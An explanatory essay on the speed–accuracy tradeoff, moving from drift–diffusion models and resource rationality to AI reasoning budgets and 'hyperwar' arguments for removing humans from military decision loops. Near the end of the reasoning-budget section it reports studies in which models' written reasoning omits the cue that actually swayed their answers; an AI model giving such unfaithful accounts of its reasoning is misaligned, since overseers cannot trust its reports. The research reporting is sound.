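# The speed–accuracy tradeoff in AI reasoning and military decision-making

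## The speed–accuracy tradeoff in laboratory decisions

The speed–accuracy tradeoff means that a decision-maker with fixed ability and information makes more errors when deciding faster. Psychologists have studied it for over a century. In 1911 V. A. C. Henmon asked people which of two lines was longer, sorted their answers by response time, and found that accuracy varied systematically with it. Later researchers found the tradeoff in monkeys, rodents and insects. It now also appears in theories of resource rationality, which concern the best use of limited time and computation, and in arguments about whether AI will speed up war beyond human control.

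In a typical experiment, participants watch a cloud of dots on a screen. Some of the dots drift together to the left or right while the rest move at random, and participants press one of two keys to report the common direction. *Humans Optimize Decision-Making by Delaying Decision Onset* describes a related motion task in which people told to be accurate took 593 milliseconds on average and got 98% of their answers right. When told to be fast, the same people took 498 milliseconds and got 90% right, making five times as many errors.

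A person's tradeoff curve plots their accuracy on one task against their decision time. Someone who becomes more careful moves along the curve, becoming more accurate but slower. A clearer view of the dots, or more skill at reading them, shifts the whole curve, so the person can become both faster and more accurate. *Decoupling speed and accuracy in an urgent decision-making task reveals multiple contributions to their trade-off* (Salinas et al., 2014) gives the example of squash, in which a professional hits the ball both faster and more accurately than a beginner. The tradeoff still applies to the professional, who would miss more often if forced to hurry.

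### Measuring the whole curve

For a long time, experiments on thinking relied heavily on reaction time. If people took longer over one task than another, researchers inferred that it required more mental work. In 1977 the psychologist Wayne Wickelgren argued against this method, because an average reaction time is only one point on a tradeoff curve, and people may pick a different point in each task. In the motion experiment above, a change of instructions made the same people look 95 milliseconds quicker. Accuracy alone has the same weakness. *Quantifying the benefits of using decision models with response time and accuracy data* (Stafford et al., 2020) explains that neither number is a direct index of a person's ability, since both also depend on how cautious the person chose to be.

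Wickelgren's remedy was to measure accuracy at many decision times and plot the curve. Salinas and colleagues quote his view that the method had "great potential to advance all areas of cognitive psychology". To get a range of decision times, an experimenter can change the deadlines, payoffs or instructions between blocks of trials, or sort the trials within a single block by response time, which captures natural variation in a person's caution and attention.

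The response-signal method gives the experimenter the tightest control. The participant sees the stimulus but withholds the answer until a tone sounds, then has a short window, at most 300 milliseconds, in which to respond. The experimenter usually discards answers outside the window. Sounding the tone earlier or later traces out the curve. *On the temporal dynamics of spatial stimulus-response transfer between spatial incompatibility and Simon tasks* gives the equation that researchers commonly fit to the results, which goes back to Wickelgren:

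d′(t) = λ[1 − exp(−β(t − δ))] for t > δ, and 0 before that.

Here d′ measures how well the person tells the two stimuli apart, with 0 meaning chance, and t is the time from the stimulus to the response. Accuracy leaves chance at time δ, climbs at a rate β, and levels off at λ. If δ = 0.3 seconds, β = 5 per second and λ = 3, the first 0.2 seconds after accuracy leaves chance raise d′ from 0 to 1.9. The next 0.2 seconds add 0.7, and the 0.4 seconds after that add only 0.35. Hurrying therefore reduces accuracy a great deal on the steep part of the curve but hardly at all on the flat part. In many simple tasks, people and animals reach the flat part quickly. Salinas and colleagues cite evidence that deliberating beyond 250 to 300 milliseconds often brings no benefit.

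Wickelgren's programme never quite became the standard approach. The curves varied in shape between experiments, and Salinas and colleagues suspect that this is why interest faded. They blame the inconsistency on the use of reaction time, which they consider a poor proxy for processing time. In their task, monkeys had to begin planning an eye movement before the colour that identified the correct target appeared. Plotting accuracy against total reaction time gave curves they call "essentially meaningless", but plotting it against the time available for viewing the colour gave a regular curve. On this view, the relationship Wickelgren wanted does exist, but time has to be measured from when the relevant information arrives.

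In a rival account, the fast-guess model of the 1960s, people either process the stimulus fully or press a key at random as soon as they notice it. Pressure to hurry raises the share of guesses, so average accuracy falls as average speed rises, even though no single decision rests on partial evidence. The model predicts that the tradeoff is a straight line from pure guessing to full processing, because every average is a blend of the same two kinds of response. *On the Utility of Integrated Speed-Accuracy Measures when Speed-Accuracy Trade-off is Present* concludes that a straight line holds at best over part of the range. In experiments with difficult visual judgments, researchers also found a tradeoff after removing the fast guesses from the data. People do guess under pressure, but guessing does not explain the whole tradeoff.

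### The drift–diffusion model

Most researchers now explain the tradeoff by supposing that evidence builds up gradually. The standard version is the drift–diffusion model. Suppose that the dots are moving right. The model keeps a running total, x, of the evidence for "right" minus the evidence for "left". The total starts at zero, and in each short interval dt it changes by

dx = A dt + c dW.

The first term is a steady push towards the correct answer. Its size, A, is the drift rate, which is larger when more dots move together or when the person processes them better. The second term is random noise of strength c, which can push the total either way. The person answers "right" when the total reaches +z and "left" when it reaches −z. The distance z is the decision threshold. A low threshold is quick to reach, but noise can easily carry the total to the wrong side, whereas a high threshold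 gives the noise time to average out.

The model derives from the sequential probability ratio test, a statistical procedure that Abraham Wald and George Barnard developed independently during the Second World War. An inspector deciding between two hypotheses examines items one at a time. After each item, the inspector multiplies a running ratio by how much more probable that observation is under one hypothesis than under the other, and stops when the ratio passes an upper or lower bound. Suppose each glimpse of the dots suggests the true direction with probability 0.6. Every "right" glimpse multiplies the odds in favour of "right" by 1.5, and every "left" glimpse divides them by 1.5. An observer who stops once one direction leads by five glimpses has odds of 7.6 to 1 in favour of that direction and will be wrong 11.6% of the time. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition,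 and making the glimpses very small and very frequent turns the running sum into the drift–diffusion process.

In 1948 Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no procedure with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average than the sequential probability ratio test. *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making* (Bogacz, Brown and colleagues, 2006) extends the result to the drift–diffusion model, which gives the fastest average decision for any chosen level of accuracy. The proof applies to a choice between two known alternatives with independent samples of evidence, and it does not determine which level of accuracy to choose. Some evidence suggests that brains do something similar. In monkeys judging moving dots, cells in an area that helps control eye movements fire increasingly fast during the trial, and the moment their firing rate reaches a fixed level predicts the response.

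Two formulas follow from the model:

Error rate = 1/(1 + exp(2Az/c²))

Mean decision time = (z/A) tanh(Az/c²)

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its argument grows. With A and c set to 1 and time measured in seconds, a threshold of 0.5 gives 26.9% errors in an average of 0.23 seconds. Raising the threshold to 1 cuts errors to 11.9% but takes 0.76 seconds, and raising it to 2 cuts them to 1.8% but takes 1.93 seconds. These are three points on a single tradeoff curve. Pew (1969), in *The Speed-Accuracy Operating Characteristic*, found across a wide variety of tasks that the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer rises in a straight line with reaction time, and the model's formulas also give a nearly straight line.

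Doubling the drift rate while keeping the threshold at 1 cuts errors from 11.9% to 1.8% and the average decision time from 0.76 to 0.48 seconds. Speed and accuracy both improve because the tradeoff curve has shifted. An observer who sees only that a decision-maker has become faster cannot tell whether the threshold fell, which lowers accuracy, or the drift rate rose, which raises it.

The formulas assume that the decision-maker chooses when to stop. If a deadline instead forces an answer at a set moment, the best available rule is to pick whichever side the evidence favours then, however slim the lead. With A and c at 1, an answer forced at 0.76 seconds is wrong 19% of the time, against 12% for someone who stops at a threshold and takes 0.76 seconds on average. Reducing errors to 12% would require a deadline of about 1.4 seconds. The threshold does better because trials end early when the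 evidence happens to be clear and run longer when it isn't, whereas a deadline gives every trial the same time. Many real situations lie between these two cases, with a person free to answer at any time up to a limit.

### How payoffs fix the best threshold

The best threshold depends on the reward for a correct answer, the penalty for an error, and the wait before the next trial. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, an error loses nothing, and each trial takes one second on top of the decision time. The average reward per second is then the share of correct answers divided by the average total length of a trial. If an error instead loses ten points, the numerator becomes the share of correct answers minus ten times the share of errors.

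| Drift rate | Threshold | Earnings per second, errors free | Earnings per second, errors cost ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.59 | −1.59 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | −0.18 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.54 |

When errors carry no penalty, the threshold of 0.5 is the best of the three for a drift rate of 1, even though it gets more than a quarter of its answers wrong. The middle threshold earns exactly as much as instant guessing would. When the penalty for an error is ten times the reward for a correct answer, the order reverses. A decision-maker then has to be right in at least ten trials out of eleven to break even, and of the three thresholds, only 2 is accurate enough. Giving up accuracy for speed is worthwhile when the penalty for mistakes is small and opportunities come quickly. The bottom row, where the drift rate is doubled, earns more than every other row under both payoffs.

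The best threshold also rises with waiting time. When errors carry no penalty, it is about 0.40 with a fixed wait of one second and about 0.84 with a fixed wait of three seconds. Longer waits make opportunities rarer, so it is worth taking more care over each one.

### Do people choose the best threshold?

In 2002 Joshua Gold and Michael Shadlen proposed that people and animals set the decision threshold that earns the most reward per unit of time. Bogacz, Hu and colleagues (2010), in *Do humans produce the speed–accuracy trade-off that maximizes reward rate?*, tested the idea on 80 adults, mostly Princeton students. Twenty judged the direction of moving dots. The other 60 decided whether more or fewer than half the cells in a 100-cell grid contained asterisks. Each correct answer paid one cent, and the top earner in every group of 20 received a further $100. Each block lasted a fixed number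 of minutes, so slower participants completed fewer trials. In three conditions, the wait between trials was half a second, one second or two seconds. In a fourth, it was half a second, plus 1.5 seconds after an error.

If people maximise reward per unit of time, four things should follow. Longer waits should make them slower and more accurate. Only the sum of the ordinary wait and the error penalty should matter, so a two-second wait with no penalty should produce the same behaviour as a half-second wait with a 1.5-second penalty. Thresholds estimated from each person's data should equal the ones that earn the most reward. Decision time, as a fraction of the total delay, should follow a specific curve that rises with the error rate, peaks at about 18% errors, and then falls.

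Across all participants, the results were mixed. People became slower and more accurate when the waits were longer. Their thresholds correlated with the optimal ones but were too high on average, and the two conditions with equal total delay did not produce equal behaviour. The curve had the predicted humped shape, but decision times were too long. When Bogacz and colleagues looked only at the 30–50% of participants who had earned the most, the results fitted all four predictions, apart from small departures such as thresholds that were still too high in one of the eight conditions in the grid task.

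Bogacz and colleagues acknowledge that it is partly circular to select the highest earners and then find that they behave like reward maximisers. They reply that the predictions also depended on the drift–diffusion model, and that a different mechanism would have required different behaviour to earn the most. This is fair, but it supports the model more than it supports the claim that people in general optimise, since half or more of the participants did not.

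The others may have been too slow because they cared about being right for its own sake. The middle 60% of earners behaved roughly as if an error cost half of what a correct answer paid, although in most conditions an error cost nothing beyond the lost cent. Their caution may also have been more sensible than it looks, because a person who does not know the best threshold loses less by overshooting it than by undershooting it. In the worked example with free errors, a threshold 0.4 above the best one yields 0.54 units a second, and one 0.4 below it yields 0.50. The experiment could not distinguish between these explanations. Either way, people who missed the optimum were usually too cautious, even though errors cost them very little.

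### What pressure to hurry changes

The account so far assumes that a person told to hurry lowers the threshold and changes nothing else. Under this assumption, which modellers call selective influence, speed instructions should affect the threshold and the difficulty of the stimulus should affect the drift rate. If the assumption is false, pressure to hurry may also worsen the processing itself, and people would drop to a lower speed–accuracy curve as well as moving along the original one.

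In *Qualitative speed-accuracy tradeoff effects that cannot be explained by the diffusion model*, Rafiei and Rahnev (2021) tested the idea that speed pressure changes only the threshold. Twenty people each made 5,000 judgments about the tilt of a striped patch that appeared for 33 milliseconds. There were five levels of contrast and five of speed pressure, from none to so much that performance fell almost to chance. A diffusion model with this assumption could not reproduce the data. Under fairly strong pressure, for example, errors came 38 milliseconds sooner than correct answers, and with no pressure they came 51 milliseconds later. When Rafiei and Rahnev let every part of the model vary, speed pressure affected the drift rate slightly more than the threshold.

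Within months, Ratcliff and Kang (2021) replied with a new analysis of the same data in *Qualitative speed-accuracy tradeoff effects can be explained*. Roger Ratcliff, whose 1978 version of the model is the one most psychologists use, and Inhan Kang pointed out that answers faster than 300 milliseconds were no better than chance. Almost every participant had pressed a key as early as 31 milliseconds after the patch appeared, which is too soon to be a reaction to it, so they were guessing. Ratcliff and Kang fitted a mixture of guesses and ordinary diffusion decisions, and estimated that guesses made up 74% of responses under the most extreme pressure, 20% at the next level and none at the other three. The mixture reproduced the awkward patterns with drift rates that depended only on contrast.

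The reply is persuasive about the drift rate in this experiment, because if one-fifth of the responses are random, fitting a model that doesn't include guessing will make the evidence look poor. But the simple account still fails, since in Ratcliff and Kang's own fit, pressure also shortened the non-decision time, the time spent seeing the stimulus and moving the hand, from 414 to 356 milliseconds. They also accept that drift rates may fall when people under heavy pressure avoid guessing, because those people may take in less of the stimulus.

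In a blinded trial, 17 teams of researchers received pairs of data sets from the moving-dots task and had to work out what the experimenters had changed between them. The teams usually identified the right factor, but many also reported unintended changes in non-decision time, and some concluded that the stimulus had changed when only the instructions had. Smith and Lilburn (2020), in *Vision for the blind*, attribute these errors to the task. The visual system seems to need around 400 milliseconds to extract a direction from a cloud of dots, so the evidence improves gradually, whereas the standard model assumes it reaches full quality at once. A hurried person decides while the evidence is still poor, which the standard model treats as a change in processing. When Smith and Lilburn let the evidence grow over time, the model fitted better overall and its estimates made more sense.

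Other experiments differ on whether instructions change the drift rate. *Are you confident enough to act?* compared eight versions of the model, and in the best one instructions changed the threshold and the non-decision time but not the drift rate. *Support for the Time-Varying Drift Rate Model of Perceptual Discrimination in Dynamic and Static Noise Using Bayesian Model-Fitting Methodology* cites a study of memory for items on a list in which speed instructions affected all three. Practice may explain some of the disagreement. In *Dissociable mechanisms of speed-accuracy tradeoff during visual perceptual learning*, people trained on moving dots over several sessions. Asking for accuracy instead of speed raised their thresholds throughout but raised the drift rate only at the beginning of training. Hurrying someone who is new to a task may therefore reduce accuracy more than a curve measured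 after practice would predict.

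## How long it pays to think, for people and for AI models

In the moving-dots experiments, payoffs and waiting times determine how long it is best to look before answering. Most thinking has no set payoffs or waiting times, so someone estimating a price or choosing a chess move also has to judge how much thought the question deserves, and that judgment takes thought too. Computer scientists met this problem when they tried to design programs that act in real time. Their answer, bounded optimality, later became the basis of a theory of human thinking.

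### From bounded optimality to resource rationality

Classical decision theory defines the rational choice as the action with the highest expected utility and ignores the work of finding it. The economist Herbert Simon pointed out that no chess player could meet this standard, because finding the best move would mean examining about 10¹²⁰ continuations. Eric Horvitz in the late 1980s, and Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian in 1995, applied the standard to the program instead of the action. A program is bounded-optimal for a machine if it performs at least as well as any other program the machine could run. A chess program on an old laptop with a two-minute clock can therefore be bounded-optimal even if it often misses the best move.

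Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, applied this definition to people. The brain takes the place of the machine, and a way of thinking takes the place of the program. The best mind m\* for a given brain is

m\* = argmax E[u(life)], over all minds m that the brain could run,

where u measures how well the person's whole life goes. The world keeps changing while the person deliberates, so slow thinking already lowers u. Since nobody can calculate this over a lifetime, Lieder and Griffiths also give a version for a single decision, in which the person uses a strategy h:

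h\* = argmax {E[u(result)] − E[cost]}, over all strategies h that the brain can carry out.

The person gives up whatever else they could have done with the same time and mental effort. Another version averages over all the environments the person might be in, given the information that experience and evolution have provided about those environments. Lieder and Griffiths suppose that evolution and learning have already produced good strategies, often very simple ones, which people can use without solving these equations themselves.

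Resource-rational analysis turns this idea into a method with five steps. The researcher first defines the problem that some mental ability solves, then assumes which operations the mind can use and how much time and effort each one takes. Next, the researcher calculates which strategy best balances accuracy against time and effort, and compares that strategy's predictions with what people do. If they don't match, the researcher revises the assumptions about the problem or about the time and effort, and repeats the process until the assumptions are realistic enough.

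Lieder and Griffiths's account of resource rationality draws only partly on research on the speed–accuracy tradeoff. That research supplied the drift–diffusion model, the formula for the threshold that earns the most reward, and the finding that people usually gather more evidence than that threshold requires. Their definition of optimality and the procedure for improving an estimate in the anchoring model described below come from computer science. The tradeoff would exist even if people used their time badly, so evidence for it is not evidence that people are resource-rational.

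According to the theory, it is sometimes best to think very little. Lieder and Griffiths describe a calculation by Edward Vul and colleagues (2014) of how many times someone should mentally simulate the outcome of a choice before making it. If acting takes at most three times as long as one simulation, a person earns the most over a long series of choices by simulating once before each. The best number of simulations rises when more is at stake.

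### Why a biased estimate can be the best one

In 1974 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and asked them whether the United Nations had more or fewer African members than the number on the wheel. They then asked the participants to estimate how many it had. Participants who saw higher numbers gave higher estimates. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from an initial value, called the anchor, and adjust too little from it.

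The resource-rational model keeps this account and adds a way to work out when it is worth stopping early. A person starts at the anchor and considers a small random change. If the new value seems more plausible than the current one, the person adopts it. If it seems less plausible, the person may still adopt it, with a probability equal to its plausibility divided by that of the current value. This is the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which statisticians use to draw samples from complicated probability distributions. After enough repetitions, the anchor no longer affects the result.

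Every step takes the same amount of time, but later steps achieve less, because each removes roughly a fixed share of the bias that is left. Suppose the anchor is 10 units from the value the person would eventually reach, each step removes a fifth of the remaining gap, each unit of error costs one point and each step costs half a point. The total cost after t steps is then

10 × 0.8ᵗ + 0.5t.

The seventh step reduces error by 0.52 points, slightly more than the half-point penalty for taking a step. The eighth would reduce it by only 0.42, so the person should stop after seven, with 2.1 units of bias left. If the penalty is a full point per step, the person should stop after four steps, with 4.1 units left. If the penalty for errors doubles and the step penalty stays at half a point, the person should stop after ten, with 1.1 units left. Some bias remains in every case because the steps needed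 to remove the rest would add more in penalties than they would save in error.

In the drift–diffusion model, thinking stops when the evidence is strong enough, whereas in the anchoring model the penalties set the number of steps in advance.

### The bus experiments

If people do make this tradeoff, they should adjust less when delay is penalized more heavily and more when errors are. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues tested both predictions with an online game in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment* (2018). Participants saw a bus timetable, ten past departure times and the moment at which a fictional commuter reached the stop, then clicked on a timeline to predict when the commuter would get on a bus. Each answer earned up to 100 points, which were worth one cent. In some rounds participants lost 30 points per second, in some they lost 10 points per unit of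 error, and in others both penalties or neither applied. They could take as long as they liked.

The researchers recruited 30 people and excluded six who had misunderstood the task. They estimated how far each of the remaining 24 adjusted from how closely their predictions followed the true times, on a scale from 0% (always giving the initial guess) to 100% (following the truth completely). Charging for time cut the average adjustment from 50.7% to 31.0%, while charging for error raised it from 31.6% to 50.1%.

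These participants had chosen their own starting points, which the researchers could only infer, so a second experiment supplied a starting point, or anchor. Before each prediction, participants said whether the commuter would leave before or after a stated time, which was three minutes after the scheduled departure of either the first or the second bus. Of 60 recruits, 43 remained after exclusions.

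| Points lost for | Adjustment, own starting point | Adjustment, supplied anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 43.6% | 30.0% |
| Error only | 57.8% | 44.4% |
| Time only | 19.6% | 24.5% |
| Both | 42.5% | 32.0% |

Penalties again changed adjustment in the predicted directions. Penalizing time lowered it from 37.2% to 28.2%. Penalizing error raised it from about 27% to 38%, based on averages of the figures in the paper's table, though the paper's text gives a smaller rise, from 31.2% to 34.2%. The result matters because Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich had argued in 2006 that people adjust only from anchors they generate themselves.

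The differences between conditions are more informative than the percentages themselves, because the researchers drew the departure times at random from the possible delays, so even a perfect forecaster would have scored below 100%. When people lost points only for time, they would have scored highest by clicking anywhere at once, but their predictions still followed the truth to some extent. This fits the earlier finding that people tend to take more care than the rewards justify, although a roughly sensible click may have taken no longer than a random one.

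The supplied anchors also had much less influence than the model implies. In the example Lieder and colleagues give, the two buses leave 20 minutes apart. If people had started at the supplied times and covered less than a third of the distance to the truth, their average predictions after high and low anchors should have differed by about 14 minutes, but they differed by only two. People may have combined the supplied time with a guess of their own, or treated it as a weak hint. The experiments are good evidence that people put more effort into an estimate when errors are penalized heavily and less when time is. They don't establish that people begin at the anchor and work away from it. They also don't show that people stop at the best point, because with only two levels of each penalty, someone who switched between a quick mode and a careful one would produce the same pattern.

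### Can the theory be wrong?

The main objection to resource rationality is that a researcher who looks long enough will find some limitation that makes almost any behaviour optimal. Several critical commentaries published with Lieder and Griffiths's article include this objection. The computer scientist Ernest Davis and the psychologist Gary Marcus argue that, taken to its extreme, the claim is meaningless because a brain's structure constrains everything it does. Where the claim does have content, they think it is false. They cite parachutists who forgot to pull their ripcords and the hundreds of people who have died taking selfies. Memory tricks also let ordinary people remember far more than they usually do, so the usual limits can't be fixed properties of the brain.

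Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs are more sympathetic, but complain that the theory leaves open which limits can be assumed. An analysis of decisions may assume limited time, one of memory limited storage, and one of language the effort of speaking. They warn that this invites "just-so" stories, and they would use a single limit throughout, the amount of information a mental system can carry. Cvetomir Dimov explains that the limits are hard to measure independently because every experiment engages several mental processes at once and its results do not isolate the capacity of any one of them.

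In their reply, Lieder and Griffiths say that they never claimed people are rational. They assume optimality to generate hypotheses, and they agree that even a long run of successes would not prove the assumption. They add that a strategy can be best on average and still fail disastrously in a particular case, so anecdotes about parachutists cannot refute the theory. They answer the main objection by saying that researchers must either measure the limits they assume or test them later. They accept that this is often difficult and that poor performance may reflect a bad strategy, a real limit or both.

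The reply is right about averages, but it does not solve the problem. To explain why people forget ten-digit numbers, Lieder and Griffiths suggest that human memory may be optimal for the environments in which it evolved. A researcher can then choose the environment, as well as the cost, after seeing the behaviour. The anchoring model has a similar weakness when nobody has measured the costs. Epley and Gilovich found that people adjust less while holding eight letters in memory. To fit the model to this result, the modellers had to set the cost of each adjustment at 4.58% of the cost of error for people memorising letters and 0.003% for everyone else, a difference of about 1,500 times.

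The objection is much weaker when the experimenter sets beforehand how much people lose by thinking longer. In the bus game, participants lost 30 points per second whatever they did, so the prediction about time could have failed. In the reward-rate experiments by Bogacz and colleagues, the prediction partly failed because most participants were slower than the optimum. Some studies also measure how far people fall short. In one set of planning tasks that Lieder and Griffiths describe, people achieved about 86% of the best possible tradeoff between decision quality and time, and made the same choices as the optimal strategy about 55% of the time. Resource rationality is therefore testable when researchers know independently what people lose by thinking longer, but close to unfalsifiable when they infer that loss from the behaviour they want to explain.

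### Reasoning budgets in AI models

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Users can often set a reasoning budget, which limits the length of these steps in tokens (words or parts of words). Plotting accuracy against the tokens used gives a rough counterpart to a person's speed–accuracy tradeoff curve.

Extra reasoning often helps on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) cites work by Charlie Snell and colleagues in which additional computation while answering could improve results more than using a larger model. But the gains have limits. The paper also cites a 2025 study by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues, who found that models' reasoning effort collapsed when the problems became hard.

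An experiment with eye charts shows how much the effect can differ between models. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (Wasif, Sandhu and Hu, 2026) tested four chatbots in July 2026 on charts filled with the letter E, turned to face left, right, up or down. The chatbots had to report the direction of each letter, once in the vendor's "Fast" mode and once in its "Thinking" mode. The researchers scored about 50,000 readings.

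| Model | Fast mode: accuracy | Fast mode: median time | Thinking mode: accuracy | Thinking mode: median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 64.1% | 8 s | 96.6% | 85 s |
| Gemini | 43.0% | 11 s | 64.4% | 46 s |
| GPT | 97.0% | 70 s | 93.3% | 104 s |

Grok and Gemini were slower and more accurate in Thinking mode than in Fast mode, as people are when told to be careful. Claude's accuracy rose only from 76.3% to 78.9%. GPT was already close to perfect in Fast mode, and in Thinking mode it took 34 seconds longer and made more than twice as many errors. Wasif and colleagues suspect that the extra reasoning sometimes overturned a correct first reading.

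These are two points per model, not full curves. The modes are product settings that may do different things at different companies, and the researchers' stopwatch times include the operator's handling of each trial. The differences in accuracy are still too large to dismiss. For Claude, using the programming interface instead of the chat app made far more difference than changing the mode. With the more detailed of two prompts, Claude scored 98.6% through the programming interface, against 71.7% in the chat app's Fast mode and 73.8% in Thinking mode, so more thinking closed little of the gap. The researchers could not tell whether image processing, hidden instructions or a different model version caused it.

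### Does more reasoning weaken an anchor?

If a model's reasoning worked like the adjustments in the anchoring model, longer reasoning should reduce the influence of an irrelevant number. Kraishan's October 2026 study tested this along with five other biases, including framing and loss aversion. Seven models from four families answered 30 short management problems, each in a neutral version and one with a biasing detail added. Kraishan asked the reasoning models for budgets of up to 8,192 tokens and recorded how many tokens they used.

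The number of tokens the models used differed greatly from their budgets. When the limit rose from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5's average use rose only from 437 to 620. GPT-5.1 used between 116 and 118 tokens at every setting above zero. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the smallest limit and kept reasoning even when Kraishan set the budget to zero. Plotting accuracy against the requested budget would therefore have produced a misleading curve for most of these models.

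Kraishan therefore compared bias with the number of tokens used, and found no model in which more reasoning reliably reduced bias. Reasoning models were also no less biased than matched models that answered directly. Anchoring appeared in all seven models, shifting answers towards the irrelevant number by an average of 16% of the answer scale. It was as strong when models reasoned the most as when they didn't reason at all. Framing effects were the reverse of those seen in people. Telling models to restate every number in the problem before answering reduced anchoring on all five anchoring problems, but only by about a tenth, and the result fell just short of statistical significance.

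In the bus game, by contrast, people's estimates followed the truth more closely when the penalty for errors rose. The comparison is loose, because those participants chose how long to think in response to penalties, whereas Kraishan changed a limit on reasoning and did not penalize time or error. Kraishan's study also had only five problems per bias, average use never exceeded about 3,400 tokens, and none of the models was among the strongest available by then. The study cannot rule out that much longer reasoning or better models would do more, but it does show that a larger reasoning budget does not reliably remove the effect of an anchor.

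### Why generating text need not accumulate evidence

In the drift–diffusion model, extra time helps because the decision-maker keeps making noisy observations of the stimulus, and their errors tend to cancel out. A language model reasoning about a fixed question receives no new information from outside. It generates each token from the question and the text it has already written, so an early mistake can affect everything that follows.

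Longer reasoning can still help when the answer depends on a series of steps. A model multiplying two large numbers needs the intermediate results, and writing them down makes them available for the next step. The benefit comes more from completing the calculation than from averaging out noise. Once the calculation is finished, further text may add nothing, and applying a wrong method for longer won't correct it.

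A developer can imitate the accumulation of evidence by having a model answer the same question many times and taking the majority answer, but this only removes mistakes that vary from one attempt to the next. It would not have removed most of the errors in the eye-chart study. When Grok misread a letter in Fast mode, it answered "right" 73% of the time. Claude in Fast mode misread every letter on the chart where all the Es faced up, so taking the majority answer would not have helped it with that chart.

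The drift–diffusion model predicts that when the evidence is misleading, deliberating longer makes errors more likely. If the drift rate is −1, so that evidence builds up for the wrong answer, and the noise is 1 as before, a threshold of 0.5 gives 73% errors, a threshold of 1 gives 88%, and a threshold of 2 gives 98%.

A model's written reasoning may not be what determines its answer. Kraishan cites experiments by Miles Turpin and colleagues in which models gave plausible explanations that never mentioned the cue that had swayed them. Yanda Chen and colleagues later found that reasoning models acknowledged such cues in only a minority of cases. The number of tokens therefore measures how much a model wrote, which may differ from how much useful work went into the answer. Longer reasoning is more like human evidence-gathering when a model can search for documents or run a program as it reasons,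 because it can then use the extra time to get information that the question did not contain.

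## Hyperwar and the claim that faster military decisions win

Slow decisions lose people money or points in the experiments described so far, and in war they may also let the enemy act first. Military writers usually discuss this danger in terms of the OODA loop, a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting that the US Air Force colonel John Boyd described in the 1970s. Daniels (2021), in *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, traces the loop to combat between two similar fighter planes. Each pilot watches the other, works out what is happening, chooses a manoeuvre and carries it out. The pilot who finishes the cycle first changes the situation while the other is still responding to the old one.

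In 2017 John Allen, a retired US Marine Corps general, and Amir Husain, the head of an AI company, used the OODA loop to define a new kind of war. In a hyperwar, human decision-making is "almost entirely absent" from the loop, which becomes nearly instantaneous. Their article "On Hyperwar" appeared in *Proceedings*, the magazine of the US Naval Institute. C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI-fueled, machine-waged future of conflict* (2017) describes the article's scenes of autonomous swarms fighting in real time. In *When machines will do the planning, executing, and adapting*, Husain and Allen expect people to set broad goals while machines make thousands of individual decisions.

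Husain and Allen base their case on the OODA loop and use almost no psychology. They credit the psychologist Daniel Kahneman with showing that judges short of glucose decided appeals wrongly, but that claim is about tiredness, not about how much accuracy a rested person loses by hurrying. Husain (2021), in *AI is Shaping the Future of War*, also starts from the loop, as does RSIS (2025), a commentary suggesting that AI could improve both speed and accuracy. White (2026), an official at the US Army War College who is more worried about the trend, cites Gary Klein's research on how experienced leaders recognise familiar patterns. Neither White nor Husain and Allen use measurements of the speed–accuracy tradeoff in their arguments.

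The hyperwar argument has three premises:

1. The side that decides faster wins.
2. Machines can decide faster than people without making more errors.
3. Human review slows the machines down.

If all three hold, armed forces that want to win will leave people out of most decisions. The conclusion also requires that the time lost to human review matters more than the errors it catches. That is more likely when a missile will arrive in seconds than when a commander is planning a strike on a building.

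### Does the faster side win?

Faster decisions clearly win in some kinds of combat. An interceptor that fires late is useless, and White points out that the Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome already predict where a threat will be and fire automatically. Husain claims much more broadly that a small force under AI control could always outmanoeuvre a far larger one, because an enemy with a slower decision loop could not respond.

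Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, objects that Boyd's theory was about more than speed. In Boyd's full version, orientation means the understanding a commander builds from culture, experience, new information and analysis. It affects what the commander notices and which actions come to mind. A paper from HCSS (2025), a Dutch research centre, likewise says Boyd thought the real advantage came from disrupting the enemy's orientation. In the drift–diffusion model, orientation is roughly what determines the drift rate. A commander who has misunderstood the situation has a negative drift rate and will reach the wrong decision however long the loop takes.

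Daniels adds that timing can matter more than speed. It may be better to wait until the enemy is exposed, and a side that cycles through decisions too quickly may lose track of what its opponent is doing. Daniels also doubts that a model of a duel applies to whole armies, in which many people run decision loops at different speeds.

However, Boyd's intended meaning does not establish who wins wars. Johnson reports that some critics consider the loop too vague to test. If they are right, it can neither support nor refute the first premise. The objection to that premise is still convincing because misunderstanding can lose battles.

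White fears that the loop is turning into what he calls "predict-act". A system forecasts what the enemy will do, attaches a confidence score, and acts automatically once the score passes a preset level, much like a decision threshold. White wants commanders to raise this level almost to certainty in an ambiguous crisis and lower it when defending against fast attacks. His advice is sound if the scores are reliable, but an enemy who feeds false data to the sensors can make the system confident and wrong, and a stricter threshold then gives little protection. White therefore also recommends teams that try to fool their own side's systems, and automatic responses that default to restraint.

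### What the DASH trials measured

The best public evidence on the second premise comes from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) trials. In DASH-2, in summer 2025, seven teams had two weeks to build tools that match weapons to targets. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, which is about 400 times faster per plan.

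Major General Robert Claude, who helped run the programme, said not all the AI plans would work. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. But the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) describes the tools' accuracy as "on par with human performance". It adds that in one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

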